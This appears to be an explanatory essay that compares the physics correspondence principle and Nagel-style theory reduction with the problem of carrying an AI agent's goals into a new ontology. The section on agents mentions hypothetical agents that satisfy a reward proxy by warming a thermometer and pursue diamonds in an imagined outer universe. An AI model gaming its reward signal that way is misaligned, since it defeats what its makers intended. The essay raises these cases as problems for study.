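# The correspondence principle and theory reduction as models for carrying values into a new theory

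## What happens to an agent's values when its theory of the world is replaced?

The correspondence principle in physics requires a new theory to give the same results as the old one wherever experiment had confirmed the old one well. Relativity, for example, must give Newton's predictions for a thrown ball. Reduction, a related idea, means deriving one theory's laws from another theory, usually using statements that link the old vocabulary to the new. Both ideas concern what people believe about the world. Since about 2011, a small literature, much of it about artificial agents, has raised a parallel problem about what an agent wants, because its goals may refer to things that don't exist in the new theory. Can the rules that carry physical knowledge from one theory to the next also carry values?

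### Agents and utility functions

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) counts any person or thing that acts to achieve a goal as an agent. Decision theory, the study of how beliefs and desires should combine into choices, represents such a goal with a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible state. The agent prefers options with higher expected utility, which is the average of these numbers over an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

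The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying an umbrella has a utility of 5, staying dry with free hands has 10, and getting wet has 0. Taking the umbrella guarantees 5. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it.

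The 5 is a utility, which most contemporary decision theorists treat as a measure of preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a way of measuring utility that goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. We offer the walker a gamble between the best outcome and the worst, and adjust the odds until she has no preference between the gamble and the middle outcome. If that happens at even odds, the middle outcome lies halfway up her scale.

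The procedure fixes where the middle outcome falls between the two ends of the scale, but leaves the choice of ends open. If we multiply all the walker's numbers by 4 and add 1, they become 21, 1 and 41. Taking the umbrella now scores 21 and leaving it scores 17, so the decision is the same. A utility function therefore has no natural zero or unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and degrees of different sizes. The relative sizes of the gaps between the numbers do matter. If the three outcomes are instead given 4, 2 and 8, which keeps their order, leaving the umbrella wins by 4.4 to 4. So if someone demands that a new utility function agree with an old one, the demand has to concern preferences, including preferences between gambles, because rescaled numbers would show the same agreement as identical ones.

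### When the theory changes

The walker's numbers apply to states that contain rain, umbrellas and a person who can get wet. The states and objects that an agent's theory uses to describe the world are the agent's ontology, and ontologies change over time. *Science-informed normativity* (2022), an essay on how values develop as science advances, describes how people once explained fire and disease by spirits and curses, then by phlogiston (a substance that burning things supposedly gave off) and miasmas (bad air), and later by oxidation and bacteria. Some old concepts, such as absolute space and time, survive as approximations, while additions such as dark matter explain new phenomena.

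These changes threaten goals to different degrees. A Victorian town council that set out to rid its streets of miasma was trying to remove something that does not exist, though the drains it built did a lot of good. Relativity leaves a wish to be punctual intact, because the differences it predicts between clocks in one town are too small for anyone to notice. The discovery of dark matter leaves earlier goals unchanged, but those goals do not rank outcomes that differ only in their dark matter.

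De Blanc is concerned with the point at which an agent can no longer apply its goal at all. A programmer who specifies a utility function by hand assigns a number to each state in the agent's ontology, so the programmer has to understand that ontology. But an agent that can never revise its ontology is not very powerful. A more useful agent starts with an ontology its makers understand and then moves to a better one.

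Suppose an agent has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. In classical physics, temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the agent's utility function takes that movement as its input. Now the agent adopts quantum physics. Atoms are no longer basic or clearly defined objects, and the new ontology may not refer to them at all. The agent can still work out how probable the various quantum states are under each of its options, but its utility function assigns no values to those states, so it can't calculate the expected utility of any option. The agent's goals are defined in an ontology it no longer believes in, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis.

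The difficulty comes more from how the programmer stated the goal than from the physics. Quantum physics has a concept of temperature, and the physicists who took up the theory in the 1920s could see which part of the new description corresponded to the old word. The agent in the example has only a function from atomic movements to numbers, with nothing to indicate which part of the new theory corresponds to temperature.

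What such an agent does next depends on how it is built. LessWrong's *Ontology identification* describes one strange possibility, an imaginary agent with unlimited computing power and the goal of making as much diamond as possible, defined as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The agent can consider only hypotheses in which atoms are basic, so it cannot adopt quantum theory when it sees the results of quantum experiments. The simplest explanation left to it is that it lives in a universe of classical atoms, where an enormous computer simulates quantum physics and sends the results to its camera. It therefore tries to increase the amount of diamond in that outer universe. To an outside observer, it behaves exactly like an agent that knows the truth but is indifferent to every universe without fundamental carbon. Nobody could build this agent, but the example suggests that an agent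 with an untranslated goal may not simply stop.

One way to avoid this problem is to state the goal in terms that never change. An agent receives the same kinds of input whatever theory it adopts, so its makers could define utility over its inputs alone. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a universal agent, works this way, trying to maximise the values that arrive on its reward channel. De Blanc objects that the people who build an agent care about what it does to its surroundings, and the reward signal is only a proxy for that. The objection seems right, because an agent whose only goal was a reading of 20 degrees could achieve it by warming the thermometer. A goal of warming the room has to refer to the room, and the theory of rooms may change. De Blanc instead proposes a translation map, a function that assigns to each state of the new ontology a state of the old one, or a probability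 distribution over old states, so that the old utilities can be used again.

### The same problem in people

*Ontological crisis in humans* (Wei Dai, 2012) begins with a robot that collects loose change around its owner's house. Its world model contains everyday objects, people and pets. A prankster replaces this model with one based on modern particle physics, and the program crashes because the utility function no longer gets the list of objects it needs. Dai observes that people are in much the same position, and that their utility functions, to the extent that they have any, apply to a world made up of the self, other people, and dumb matter. In this everyday model, pain is something like a label on a person, and a selfish man needs only to treat the object marked as himself differently from the rest. Physics has no labels for pain and doesn't mark any object as the self.

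Yet people's values rarely break down when they learn physics. According to Dai, they keep their old ontology and values, and add some rules for using physics in limited circumstances. An engineer can use quantum mechanics to design a chip and still think of family members as whole people. Dai considers this rather clever, because people don't have to decide exactly which patterns of particles constitute pain or themselves. He doubts that it can last, because in a future where people exist in huge numbers of copies, or merge into group minds without clear boundaries, the everyday model would no longer distinguish one person from another. He also takes seriously the possibility that there is no satisfactory way to translate the old values into the new ontology, in which case nihilism would be the correct response.

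Several readers of the post denied that there was any crisis. One said that learning apples are made of atoms had caused no difficulty in eating them. Another asked for a concrete moral problem of this kind and received two: when a fetus becomes able to feel pain that matters morally, and which animals can feel such pain. Both sides had a point, because the everyday model works well for apples but a fetus is near the limit of the range where it works.

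People also disagreed over what counts as a crisis. The wiki of LessWrong, the forum where Dai posted, gives a believer's loss of faith in God as a clear human example. Dai disagrees, because a world of gods, people and matter differs very little from the same world without the gods, and far less than either differs from a world of particles. But the severity of a crisis seems to depend on how much of the agent's utility function relied on what was removed, rather than on the distance between the two ontologies. A believer whose every project referred to God may lose more than a physicist who learns about quarks. A commenter under the post made a similar point, that it seems harder to cope with learning that something is unreal than with learning that it is not fundamental.

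The ordinary human practice may be defensible and not only convenient. *Science-informed normativity* lists pretending to have the old ontology, and acting on the old values, as an unreasonable response to a new one. Most of us would think someone irrational if they had given up the concept of souls but still valued people's souls. Dai's engineer can look uncomfortably similar. But someone who calculates the load on a bridge with Newton's mechanics isn't pretending that Newton was right about everything. She is justified in using the old equations because the newer theories very nearly agree with them for objects of that size at those speeds. Perhaps the everyday model of people and their pains is justified in the same way, within similar limits, whereas the concept of a soul, if there are no souls, has no range in which it is nearly right.

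### Holding values to the standard of physics

For centuries, physics has dealt with changes of theory by requiring continuity with past successes. *A Correspondence Theorem in the Maximum Entropy Framework* explains the correspondence principle by pointing out that classical mechanics worked no less well after the discovery of quantum mechanics. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* extends the idea to values, arguing that just as heliocentric astronomy had to account for the same sunrise everyone had always seen, new theories about what things consist of should by default leave what people value unchanged. This is a claim about how one ought to respond to a discovery, so it would not be refuted by people who respond otherwise. One of Dai's readers suggested something similar for the robot, starting from the requirement that it should still gather change in its original surroundings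 after adopting the new world model, but added that this would leave a great deal undetermined.

Value correspondence here means that a new utility function must agree with the old one wherever the old theory was adequate. The comparison with physics combines two ideas, and one can hold without the other.

One requirement is agreement in a limit. As conditions approach those in which the old theory worked well, the new utility function should come to rank the options as the old one did. The agent with the temperature goal should heat an ordinary living room as it did before, whatever it now believes about atoms.

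The other is a link between terms, which philosophers of science call a bridge law, as when a textbook identifies the temperature of a gas with the mean kinetic energy of its molecules. With such a link, the agent can identify what its old goal was about in the new theory. Finding one takes work even when no values are at stake. *Natural Latents* (2025), a mathematical paper, examines the conditions under which one agent can guarantee that its concepts will translate into those of another agent with a different model of the same environment. It treats the survival of scientific concepts in new theories as a case of the same question.

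An agent could match its old values in familiar situations without any link between the theories, by keeping a list of those situations and their values. But the list would give it no values for other situations. A link does, though they may not be the values anyone wanted. For example, the temperature of the air in a living room and the average energy of its molecules' motion rise and fall together, in both the old physics and the new. Near absolute zero they no longer do, because in quantum theory particles keep some energy of motion even at the lowest possible temperature. An agent cooling a sample that far would need to know which of the two it had cared about, and its record in living rooms is compatible with either.

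It is unclear whether the correspondence requirement is coherent when applied to values. Physicists call a theory adequate within a stated error, such as a few millimetres. But an agent might care intensely about exactly the thing that the old theory got slightly wrong, in which case a tiny error in prediction is a large error in value. Gambles can also mix familiar outcomes with outcomes that the old theory cannot describe, and an agent may keep all its old preferences and still have no view about such a mixture.

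The other question is what, if anything, could enforce the requirement. Astronomers can use a telescope to find out that a new theory of gravity gives the wrong orbit for Mercury, but no instrument can detect that a new utility function omits something the old one counted. An agent that judges by the new function will not see the omission as a loss.

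## What must a new physical theory preserve of the old one?

The phrase "correspondence principle" comes from Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who proposed a quantum model of the atom in 1913, but he meant something narrower by it than physicists do now. In Bohr's model, an electron can occupy only certain orbits, numbered n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and it gives off light when it jumps from one orbit to another. The energy difference between the two orbits fixes the light's frequency. In classical physics, an orbiting charge instead gives off light all the time, at frequencies that depend on its motion.

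Any repeating motion is a sum of simple oscillations called harmonics, whose frequencies are whole-number multiples of the basic one. A classical atom would give off light at the frequency of every harmonic in its electron's motion. Bohr found several connections between these harmonics and the quantum jumps. When n is large, a jump of one orbit gives light of almost the same frequency as the first harmonic, a jump of two orbits matches the second, and the strength of each harmonic indicates how probable the matching jump is. For small n as well as large, a jump of a given size can happen only if the motion contains the harmonic with the same number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bohr's Correspondence Principle* gives the example of an electron in orbit 100 whose motion contains only the first and third harmonics. It can jump to orbit 99 or 97, but not to 98.

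Historians disagree about which of these connections Bohr had in mind. The philosopher Alisa Bokulich (2009), in *Three Puzzles about Bohr's Correspondence Principle*, argues for the last, the rule about which jumps can happen. Bohr claimed that his principle applied to small quantum numbers, that it was a law of quantum theory, and that the new quantum mechanics of 1925 gave it a precise form. These claims are puzzling if the principle was about agreement at large n, but make sense if it was a rule about jumps. Hydrogen's red line comes from a jump of one orbit, and its green line from a jump of two. In a 1922 lecture, Bohr called the green line the octave of the red. He acknowledged that the green light doesn't have twice the frequency of the red, as a true octave would (it has about 1.35 times), but he still called this relationship the correspondence principle.

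The textbook rule is different. In a 1933 textbook, Max Born attributed to Bohr the demand that quantum mechanics reach the same results as classical mechanics for large masses and large orbits, which physicists usually express as the limit in which n goes to infinity. When Bohr's collaborator Léon Rosenfeld suggested the same reading to him, Bohr protested that this was not a principle at all but "an obvious requirement for the theory."

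### Post's General Correspondence Principle

Philosophers of science have found it hard to state what a new theory must preserve of the old one. In 1971, Heinz Post proposed the General Correspondence Principle, which says that any acceptable new theory should account for the old theory's success by "degenerating" into the old theory under the conditions in which tests had confirmed it well.

Hartmann (2002), in *On correspondence*, writes Post's more careful version as S\* = T(L|Q). S\* is the well-confirmed part of the old theory, L|Q is the new theory restricted by some condition Q, such as low speed, and T translates the result into the old vocabulary. T does for a theory's statements roughly what de Blanc's translation map does for an agent's states. One of Post's favourite examples was the periodic table. Quantum mechanics replaced the older ideas about what atoms are, but the chemical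 elements stayed in the same order, and Post did not expect any later revolution to disturb that order. He thought the lower levels of a theory tend to survive while the higher, less tested levels change.

Post intended the principle both as a description of the last 300 years of physics and chemistry and as a rule that theories breaking it should be discarded. The one exception he found was quantum mechanics, because he did not think anyone could fully recover classical mechanics from it. He kept the principle and concluded that quantum mechanics was probably incomplete. Hartmann points out the irony that following this rule would mean discarding the best theory we have.

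Hartmann also objects that it isn't always clear which old theory a new one has to correspond to. When he wrote, physicists had spent nearly fifteen years studying materials that conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. Some wanted a theory close to the accepted account of ordinary superconductors, while others proposed theories that did not reduce to that account in any limit. Post's principle would rule out the latter theories only if the two kinds of material belonged to a single subject, which was part of what the physicists were trying to find out.

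Hartmann also counts seven ways in which successive theories can correspond, and many pairs of theories show only some of them. Bohr's model and modern quantum mechanics give the same numbers for the spectrum of hydrogen, from very different assumptions. The harmonic oscillator, an idealised weight on a spring, appears in both classical mechanics and quantum theory, but a shared model doesn't guarantee that the new theory explains why the old one worked. He suspects that no single principle covers all these kinds of correspondence. Radder (1991), in *Heuristics and the generalized correspondence principle*, had already concluded that the principle needs qualifying and has a limited scope.

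### Kinetic energy at low and high speeds

The energy of a moving body is the example that best fits Post's description. In Newton's mechanics, a body of mass m moving at speed v has kinetic energy ½mv². In special relativity, its kinetic energy is (γ − 1)mc², where m is the body's mass at rest, c is the speed of light, and γ is 1/√(1 − v²/c²). The two formulas look very different, and the second contains the speed of light, which has no role in Newton's mechanics.

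To compare them, we can write γ as a series in powers of v²/c²:

γ = 1 + ½(v²/c²) + ⅜(v²/c²)² + …

Subtracting 1 and multiplying by mc² gives

(γ − 1)mc² = ½mv² (1 + ¾v²/c² + …).

Newton's formula is the first term, and the rest of the bracket is a correction that shrinks with the square of the speed. The table gives the energies as fractions of mc².

| Speed | Newton | Relativity | Relativity's excess over Newton |
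|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01c | 0.000050000 | 0.000050004 | 0.0075% |
| 0.1c | 0.00500 | 0.00504 | 0.76% |
| 0.6c | 0.18 | 0.25 | 39% |
| 0.9c | 0.41 | 1.29 | 220% |

At about 3,000 kilometres a second, which is one per cent of the speed of light and a hundred times the Earth's orbital speed, Newton's formula is still wrong by less than one part in ten thousand.

The table shows no speed at which Newton's formula suddenly stops working. An engineer who can tolerate an error of 1% can use it up to a little over a tenth of the speed of light, but for an error of one part in a million, the limit is around 350 kilometres a second. A theory's domain of validity, the range of conditions in which its results are accurate, therefore means little without a stated acceptable error.

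The subtraction of 1 removed the body's rest energy. In relativity, a body's total energy is γmc², which equals mc² when the body is at rest. Hartmann credits Radder with observing that E = mc² does not reduce to any equation in Newton's mechanics, however slowly the body moves. So even in the most favorable case, only some of the new theory's equations have counterparts in the old one.

### Limits that are not smooth

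The relativistic formula approaches Newton's gradually, but not every formula approaches its limit this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* shows the difference with two quadratic equations that contain a small number ε. The first, x² + x − 9ε = 0, has a regular limit, which means that as ε shrinks, its solutions approach those of the equation with ε set to zero. The solutions are about 0.083 and −1.083 when ε is 0.01, and about 0.0009 and −1.0009 when ε is 0.0001. When ε is zero, the equation becomes x² + x = 0, and its solutions are 0 and −1.

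The second equation is εx² + x − 9 = 0. At ε = 0.01 its solutions are about 8.3 and −108, and at ε = 0.0001 they are about 8.99 and −10,009. As ε shrinks, one solution approaches 9 and the other goes to minus infinity. The equation has two solutions however small a positive ε is, but when ε is exactly zero the squared term disappears and the only solution is 9. This is a singular limit, at which the results for small ε do not smoothly approach the result for zero.

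Batterman (1995), in *Theories between theories*, argues that the step from relativity to Newtonian mechanics is regular and that the step from quantum to classical mechanics is singular. In the quantum case the small quantity is ħ, Planck's constant divided by 2π. Because ħ has a fixed value in nature, letting it go to zero is a way of describing systems so large that ħ hardly matters. Batterman also classes as singular the step from the wave theory of light to the older ray theory, where the small quantity is the wavelength.

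At short wavelengths, the wave theory of light preserves the ray theory's predictions of average brightness but not its predictions at each point. Suppose we split a laser beam in two and let the halves cross on a screen, where each alone would give a brightness of 1. In the ray theory, the brightness is 2 wherever they overlap. In the wave theory, the overlap has stripes, with brightness ranging from 0 to 4. Shortening the wavelength narrows the stripes but doesn't change that range, so the brightness at a given point does not approach 2. However, a detector wider than a few stripes reads about 2 at every wavelength that is short enough.

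For Batterman, only the relativity case is a genuine reduction. In the other two, he allows for further theories that describe the region near the limit, such as semiclassical mechanics, which lies between the quantum and classical theories. Batterman and others have inferred that higher-level properties cannot be explained in lower-level terms when the limit is singular. Andrew Wayne (2012), in *Emergence and singular limits*, rejects this inference, using a well-studied type of oscillator whose behaviour can be fully explained in those terms despite a singular limit. Rosaler (2013), in *Inter-theory relations in physics*, calls the popular picture, in which an old theory is simply a limit of the new one, an oversimplification.

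This makes Post's exception look less serious. Wave optics would also break the rule if a new theory had to match the old one at every point, but it satisfies the rule if the two only have to agree on what a detector of ordinary size would record. Bohr said something similar about quantum theory. He expected only the statistical results to agree and insisted that the processes behind them remained as different as ever.

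### Equations, entities and explanations

A new theory can't preserve the whole of the old one. For example, in Newton's mechanics a steady push can bring a body to any speed, but in Einstein's the body can never reach the speed of light.

The equations are a better candidate, since ½mv² did come out of the relativistic formula. But the historian Thomas Kuhn objected in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that the symbols no longer mean the same thing. *To What Physics Corresponds* (Saunders, 1993) discusses a sharp version of this objection from the philosopher Hartry Field. Relativity has two quantities that could be called mass, the rest mass and the total relativistic mass, and at 0.6c the second is 1.25 times the first. Field thought there was no good answer to the question of which one Newton meant. Newton's instruments could not have distinguished the two at the speeds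 he knew about.

Kuhn had another argument against settling for equations. Any theory can be protected from contradiction by limiting it to what had been tested at the time, but it then becomes a catalogue of past observations. Einstein never contradicted Newton's laws if they only ever applied to slow bodies, the only ones anybody had tested. In the same way, no later chemistry could contradict phlogiston theory if it only ever applied to the experiments that chemists had done by then. Saunders agrees that recovering a few formulas is not enough. He thinks dynamics keeps its mathematical structure, meaning the way its quantities fit together. In both Newton's and Einstein's theories, for instance, energy is the quantity that stays constant because the laws are the same at all times, and momentum is the quantity that stays constant because they are the same in all places.

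Saunders's most surprising case comes from astronomy. Ptolemy placed each planet on a small circle, an epicycle, whose centre travelled around a larger circle. Copernicus moved the Sun to the middle and kept using epicycles. A sum of such circular motions is mathematically the same as the sum of harmonics that Bohr applied to his electrons, so the technique has outlasted every model of the heavens that used it. Copernicus dropped one of Ptolemy's devices, the equant, which allowed a planet's motion around the large circle to be uneven. Larry Laudan, a philosopher who argued against the idea that successive theories get closer to the truth, counts this as a failure of correspondence. But according to a historian whom Saunders quotes, Copernicus in old age considered getting rid of the equant his greatest service to astronomy.

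Entities survive changes of theory less well than structures do. Many philosophers have wondered, as Worrall puts it in *How to Remain (Reasonably) Optimistic*, how a theory could predict so well and be radically wrong about what is going on behind the phenomena. *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (Laudan 1981) argues that this has happened repeatedly. Neither caloric nor the ether exists, yet theories that relied on them succeeded. Caloric, a fluid that scientists once identified with heat, helped them explain how heat spreads and what part it plays in chemical reactions. The ether, the medium in which light waves supposedly travelled, was even more successful. Augustin Fresnel's ether theory predicted a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a round disc, which seemed absurd until an experiment confirmed it. James Clerk Maxwell thought the ether better confirmed than any other theoretical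 entity in physics.

A realist can retreat to the claim that only some of a successful theory's terms need to refer to real things. Laudan answers that the realist then has no reason to demand that the next theory keep any particular term. This seems right, and it means nobody could have defended the ether by appealing to continuity.

Saunders argues that physics lost less by giving up the ether than Laudan suggests, though he does not try to save the ether itself. In the nineteenth century Hermann von Helmholtz treated the ether as another electrical material, like glass, and almost everything physicists worked out on that basis still applies to actual materials. Relativity also ended the search for a mechanical model of the ether that explained light, but no one had produced a satisfactory one.

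Hartmann finds this style of defence too easy, because Saunders tends to call a part of a theory insignificant when it fails to carry over. I think Saunders is right about the ether, since the mechanical models had failed before Einstein wrote anything. Hartmann's complaint is stronger where the old explanation had worked. In Kuhn's standard example, from chemistry, followers of the phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble each other much more than their ores do by saying that all metals contain phlogiston. Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen chemistry was better in most ways, but it had no explanation for this resemblance. Philosophers call the loss of such an explanation a Kuhn-loss.

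Lavoisier's theory didn't contradict the old observations, but it left some of them unexplained, such as the shine of metals. Chemists accepted this because of what they gained elsewhere. Laudan himself allows that a new theory can be preferable even if it explains less. So a theory that gives the wrong result for a thrown ball has a far more serious problem than one that leaves the shine of copper unexplained for a century.

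The part of a theory that instruments can check survives most reliably, and its account of the underlying things that explain those measurements survives least reliably. Values can attach to either part. The wish to be punctual, for example, is tied to what clocks measure, while the campaign against miasma was tied to a supposed cause of disease.

### Shaffer's objections

Suppose a new theory must preserve only the well-confirmed results of the old one. We still need to state this rule precisely, and Shaffer (2008) argues in *Re-formulating The Generalized Correspondence Principle* that philosophers have misstated it. They usually state it as the logical claim that the new theory, together with some special condition such as low speed, implies the old theory. If this is true of two theories, it is always true, whichever came first, and it doesn't tell scientists what to do. Shaffer thinks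 the principle was always meant as advice that, when replacing a failed theory, we should keep as much of it as we can while removing its conflict with the data.

He also thinks the usual formulation fails as logic. If a new theory and a special condition together imply the old theory, then whenever the old theory is false, the new theory or the condition must be false too. Take Galileo's law that all bodies fall with the same constant acceleration, which is supposed to follow from Newton's mechanics for falls from small heights. A feather dropped from a table breaks Galileo's law because of the air, even though the table is low and Newton's mechanics is not at fault. We could add the absence of air to the conditions, and then the absence of magnets, but there may always be another unknown cause. Even with nothing interfering, the match is rarely exact. At 0.01c, the speed is low and relativity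 is correct, but Newton's formula is still off by 0.0075%.

The principle has its own difficulties as advice. Following it means making the smallest change that removes the conflict, but logicians who study belief revision have not agreed on how to measure the size of a change. Shaffer also asks why we should follow it. One answer is that keeping continuity is part of what we call science, but this makes the rule a convention, and in his view scientists have often broken it. Another answer is that well-confirmed information is valuable, so we shouldn't throw it away needlessly.

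Shaffer replies to this second answer that evidence supports a theory's equations only under an interpretation, as statements about mass or heat, for example. Concepts change between theories, so defenders of the principle usually ask the new theory to keep only the old equations and constants. They are therefore asking us to keep the well-confirmed parts of the old theory in a form in which they are not confirmed. Shaffer concludes that science may well be obliged to follow the principle, but that nobody has yet given an adequate reason to think so.

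The argument works against preserving formulas for their own sake, but it has less force against preserving results, because many results have a meaning that does not depend on either theory. If we fire a stream of particles into a block of metal, the block warms up, and the rise in temperature shows how much kinetic energy the particles had. Followers of Newton and Einstein would expect different temperatures for fast particles, but they could check their predictions with the same thermometer. Saunders allows that physicists can refer to laboratory apparatus somewhat independently of their theories, although he warns that a later theory could change how we understand even this.

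### Why the old observations still count

In *The Epistemic, the Cognitive, and the Social*, Laudan lists rules that scientists use to judge theories. One is that a theory must explain the known facts, and another is that it must capture its rivals as limiting cases. The first is much easier to justify, and much of the second follows from it.

Suppose physicists have measured the kinetic energy of slow bodies to within 0.1%, and Newton's formula agrees with every measurement to that accuracy. Any new theory must also agree with those measurements to within 0.1%. Two formulas that both lie within 0.1% of the same measurement can differ by at most about 0.2%, so the new theory must agree with Newton's to within about 0.2% for those bodies, even if it was developed independently. Relativity meets this requirement easily. A theory that gave a thrown ball 5% more energy than Newton's formula does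 would fail, however accurate it was near the speed of light.

This is presumably why Bohr found the requirement too obvious to call a principle. The old theory matters in this argument only as a convenient summary of a great many measurements, so agreeing with it is a quick way of agreeing with them. The argument doesn't require a smooth limit, or the survival of any entity, equation or explanation. Nor does it require agreement outside the range that physicists have tested, or agreement closer than their instruments could detect. Relativity could therefore depart from Newton's mechanics at 0.6c without contradicting a single measurement of a slow body. We do have to assume that nothing peculiar happens between the speeds that someone has measured, but we already needed that assumption to trust the old theory.

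The argument depends on both sides accepting the measurements and caring about accuracy. Kuhn, despite his emphasis on revolutions, came to think that they nearly always do. McMullin's *Rationality and Paradigm Change in Science* quotes him as calling accuracy, scope and fruitfulness "permanent attributes of science", even if individual scientists weigh them differently. McMullin sees one major exception, the long change from Aristotle's physics to Newton's. Galileo's followers relied on measurement and idealised cases in ways that the Aristotelians considered illegitimate, so careful measurements could not settle the dispute between them.

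## What does reducing one theory to another take?

We could compare Newton's and Einstein's formulas for kinetic energy directly because both contain mass and speed. Thermodynamics, the science of heat, has less in common with the mechanics of moving particles. Its laws refer to temperature, a term that mechanics doesn't contain. Even so, physicists say that nineteenth-century work on molecules reduced much of thermodynamics to mechanics. In *The Structure of Science* (1961), the philosopher Ernest Nagel gave the account of this reduction that later writers have mostly either revised or criticized.

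### Nagel's two conditions

Nagel treats reduction as explanation by deduction. The laws of the reduced theory must follow logically from the reducing theory plus any extra assumptions the deduction needs. He calls this condition derivability.

In the easy cases, both theories use the same vocabulary. Galileo's law of falling bodies and Newton's mechanics, which absorbed it, both concern distances, times and accelerations. Nagel calls such reductions homogeneous. He thinks they raise no special logical puzzles, although this one changed how people saw the world by putting falling stones and planets under the same laws.

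The harder reductions, which Nagel calls heterogeneous, involve a term that the reducing theory lacks. He imagines a man who understands temperature only as the reading on a mercury thermometer. If the man is told that a substance melts at 15,000 degrees, he may think the claim is meaningless, because mercury turns to vapour at about 350 °C. This puzzle goes away once he learns that electrical resistance also changes with temperature and can be measured instead. Then he reads that the temperature of a gas is the mean kinetic energy of its molecules, and that a single molecule has no temperature. This is more puzzling, because someone who says that the milk is at 10 °C doesn't mean anything about molecules.

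Apart from some trivial exceptions, a valid argument can't have a term in its conclusion that is missing from its premises, so premises about positions and speeds alone can't lead to a conclusion about temperature. Nagel's other condition, connectability, therefore requires a bridge law for each missing term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* points out that Nagel didn't use the term "bridge law" himself.

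Nagel uses this point against Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined an intelligence that knew the position and momentum of every particle and all the forces between them, and could therefore predict the future in every detail. Without a bridge law, this being could not deduce by logic alone that tomorrow will be warm.

### From moving molecules to the gas law

Physicists wanted to derive the law pV = NkT, where p is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, N the number of molecules, T the temperature in kelvins, and k Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The kinetic theory of gases assumes that molecules are tiny and perfectly elastic, affect each other only when they collide, and are equally likely to move in any direction.

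Suppose a molecule of mass m is in a cubic box with sides of length L, and moves towards one wall at speed u. When it bounces off, its momentum in that direction changes from mu to −mu, so it gives the wall momentum 2mu. It hits the wall again after travelling to the opposite wall and back, which takes 2L/u. The average force on the wall is therefore 2mu divided by 2L/u, or mu²/L. Dividing by the wall's area, L², gives a pressure of mu²/V, where V = L³ is the volume of the box.

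For N molecules, pV = Nm⟨u²⟩, where the angle brackets mean an average over the molecules. Because they favour no direction, ⟨u²⟩ is one third of ⟨v²⟩, where v is a molecule's full speed. Its kinetic energy E is ½mv², so

pV = ⅓Nm⟨v²⟩ = ⅔N⟨E⟩.

This equation is pure mechanics and statistics, and does not mention temperature. The bridge law is

⟨E⟩ = (3/2)kT.

Substituting it gives pV = ⅔N × (3/2)kT = NkT, which is the gas law.

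At 300 K, or about 27 °C, the bridge law gives a mean kinetic energy of 1.5 × 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300, which is about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules per molecule. A nitrogen molecule with that much energy moves at a little over 500 metres a second.

### Where the textbook case oversimplifies

Brittan (1970) gave a similar sketch and admitted that it came "at the price of vast oversimplification". One problem is that the bridge law includes only some of the molecules' energy. It leaves out the rotational energy of nitrogen molecules, which at room temperature is about two thirds of the energy it includes. It also has to leave out any motion of the gas as a whole. A cylinder of nitrogen in an airliner flying at 250 metres a second has nearly a quarter more kinetic energy per molecule, measured from the ground, than the same cylinder at rest, but it isn't any warmer.

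A gas can also have the right mean kinetic energy without having a settled temperature. If all its molecules moved at exactly the same speed, they would have a mean kinetic energy, but the gas would not be in equilibrium until collisions had produced the usual spread of speeds. *Is thermodynamics fundamental?* (2022) flatly rejects many philosophers' claim that temperature is simply mean molecular kinetic energy.

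Real gases depart from the law as well. If we squeeze 44 grams of carbon dioxide into a litre at 300 K, pV = NkT predicts a pressure of 24.9 bar (one bar is roughly atmospheric pressure). The law of the Dutch physicist Johannes van der Waals, which allows for the size of the molecules and the attraction between them, gives about 22.4 bar, which is much closer to the actual pressure.

Nagel treats this correction as a strength of the reduction. Physicists could derive van der Waals's law too by changing the special assumptions about molecules and keeping Newton's mechanics. If the kinetic theory had yielded only the simple gas law, he writes, it would have been "dead wood from which only artificially suspended fruit could be gathered". Anyone can deduce a law from premises invented for the purpose, so he also asks that the premises have independent support and that the reduction lead to something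 new.

Boltzmann's version of statistical mechanics groups microscopic arrangements that look alike on a large scale and assigns one temperature to each group. According to *Reducing Thermodynamics to Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics* (2022), that temperature only approximates the mean kinetic energy, unless the groups are too small to be useful. No one can derive a strict universal law from a statistical theory, according to *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008). In thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated body never falls, whereas in statistical mechanics a noticeable fall is possible but extraordinarily improbable.

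### What kind of statement is a bridge law?

Nagel argues that the bridge law is either a convention or a statement of fact. He rules out the idea that its two sides mean the same thing, because people used the word "temperature" competently before they knew about molecules, and no textbook proves the law by analysing words.

The case for treating the bridge law as a convention starts from the fact that nobody can test the kinetic theory until someone has linked its terms to something measurable. If the bridge law is the first such link, an experiment can test only the theory and the law together, as Rosaler explains in a review of the objections to Nagel. Some physicists write the law as a definition. *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (2021), for example, uses the symbol for a definition to set temperature equal to a multiple of the energy per molecule.

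But physicists can also work out the energy of molecules without a thermometer. Nagel's examples are measurements of a gas's viscosity and of how it conducts heat. In 1920, Otto Stern measured the speeds of silver atoms coming off a hot wire and found roughly what the kinetic theory predicted. Such methods make the bridge law a claim that could turn out to be false. Nagel concludes that whether the law is a definition or a hypothesis depends on how we set out the theory.

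He also considers the reply that "temperature" has changed its meaning to molecular energy, so no bridge law is necessary. But the old gas law was about what thermometers measure, so deriving it still requires the hypothesis that thermometers measure temperature in the new sense, and that hypothesis needs evidence. A programmer who redefined "temperature" in an agent's goal would face the same difficulty, because the new definition couldn't show that the goal had been about molecular energy all along.

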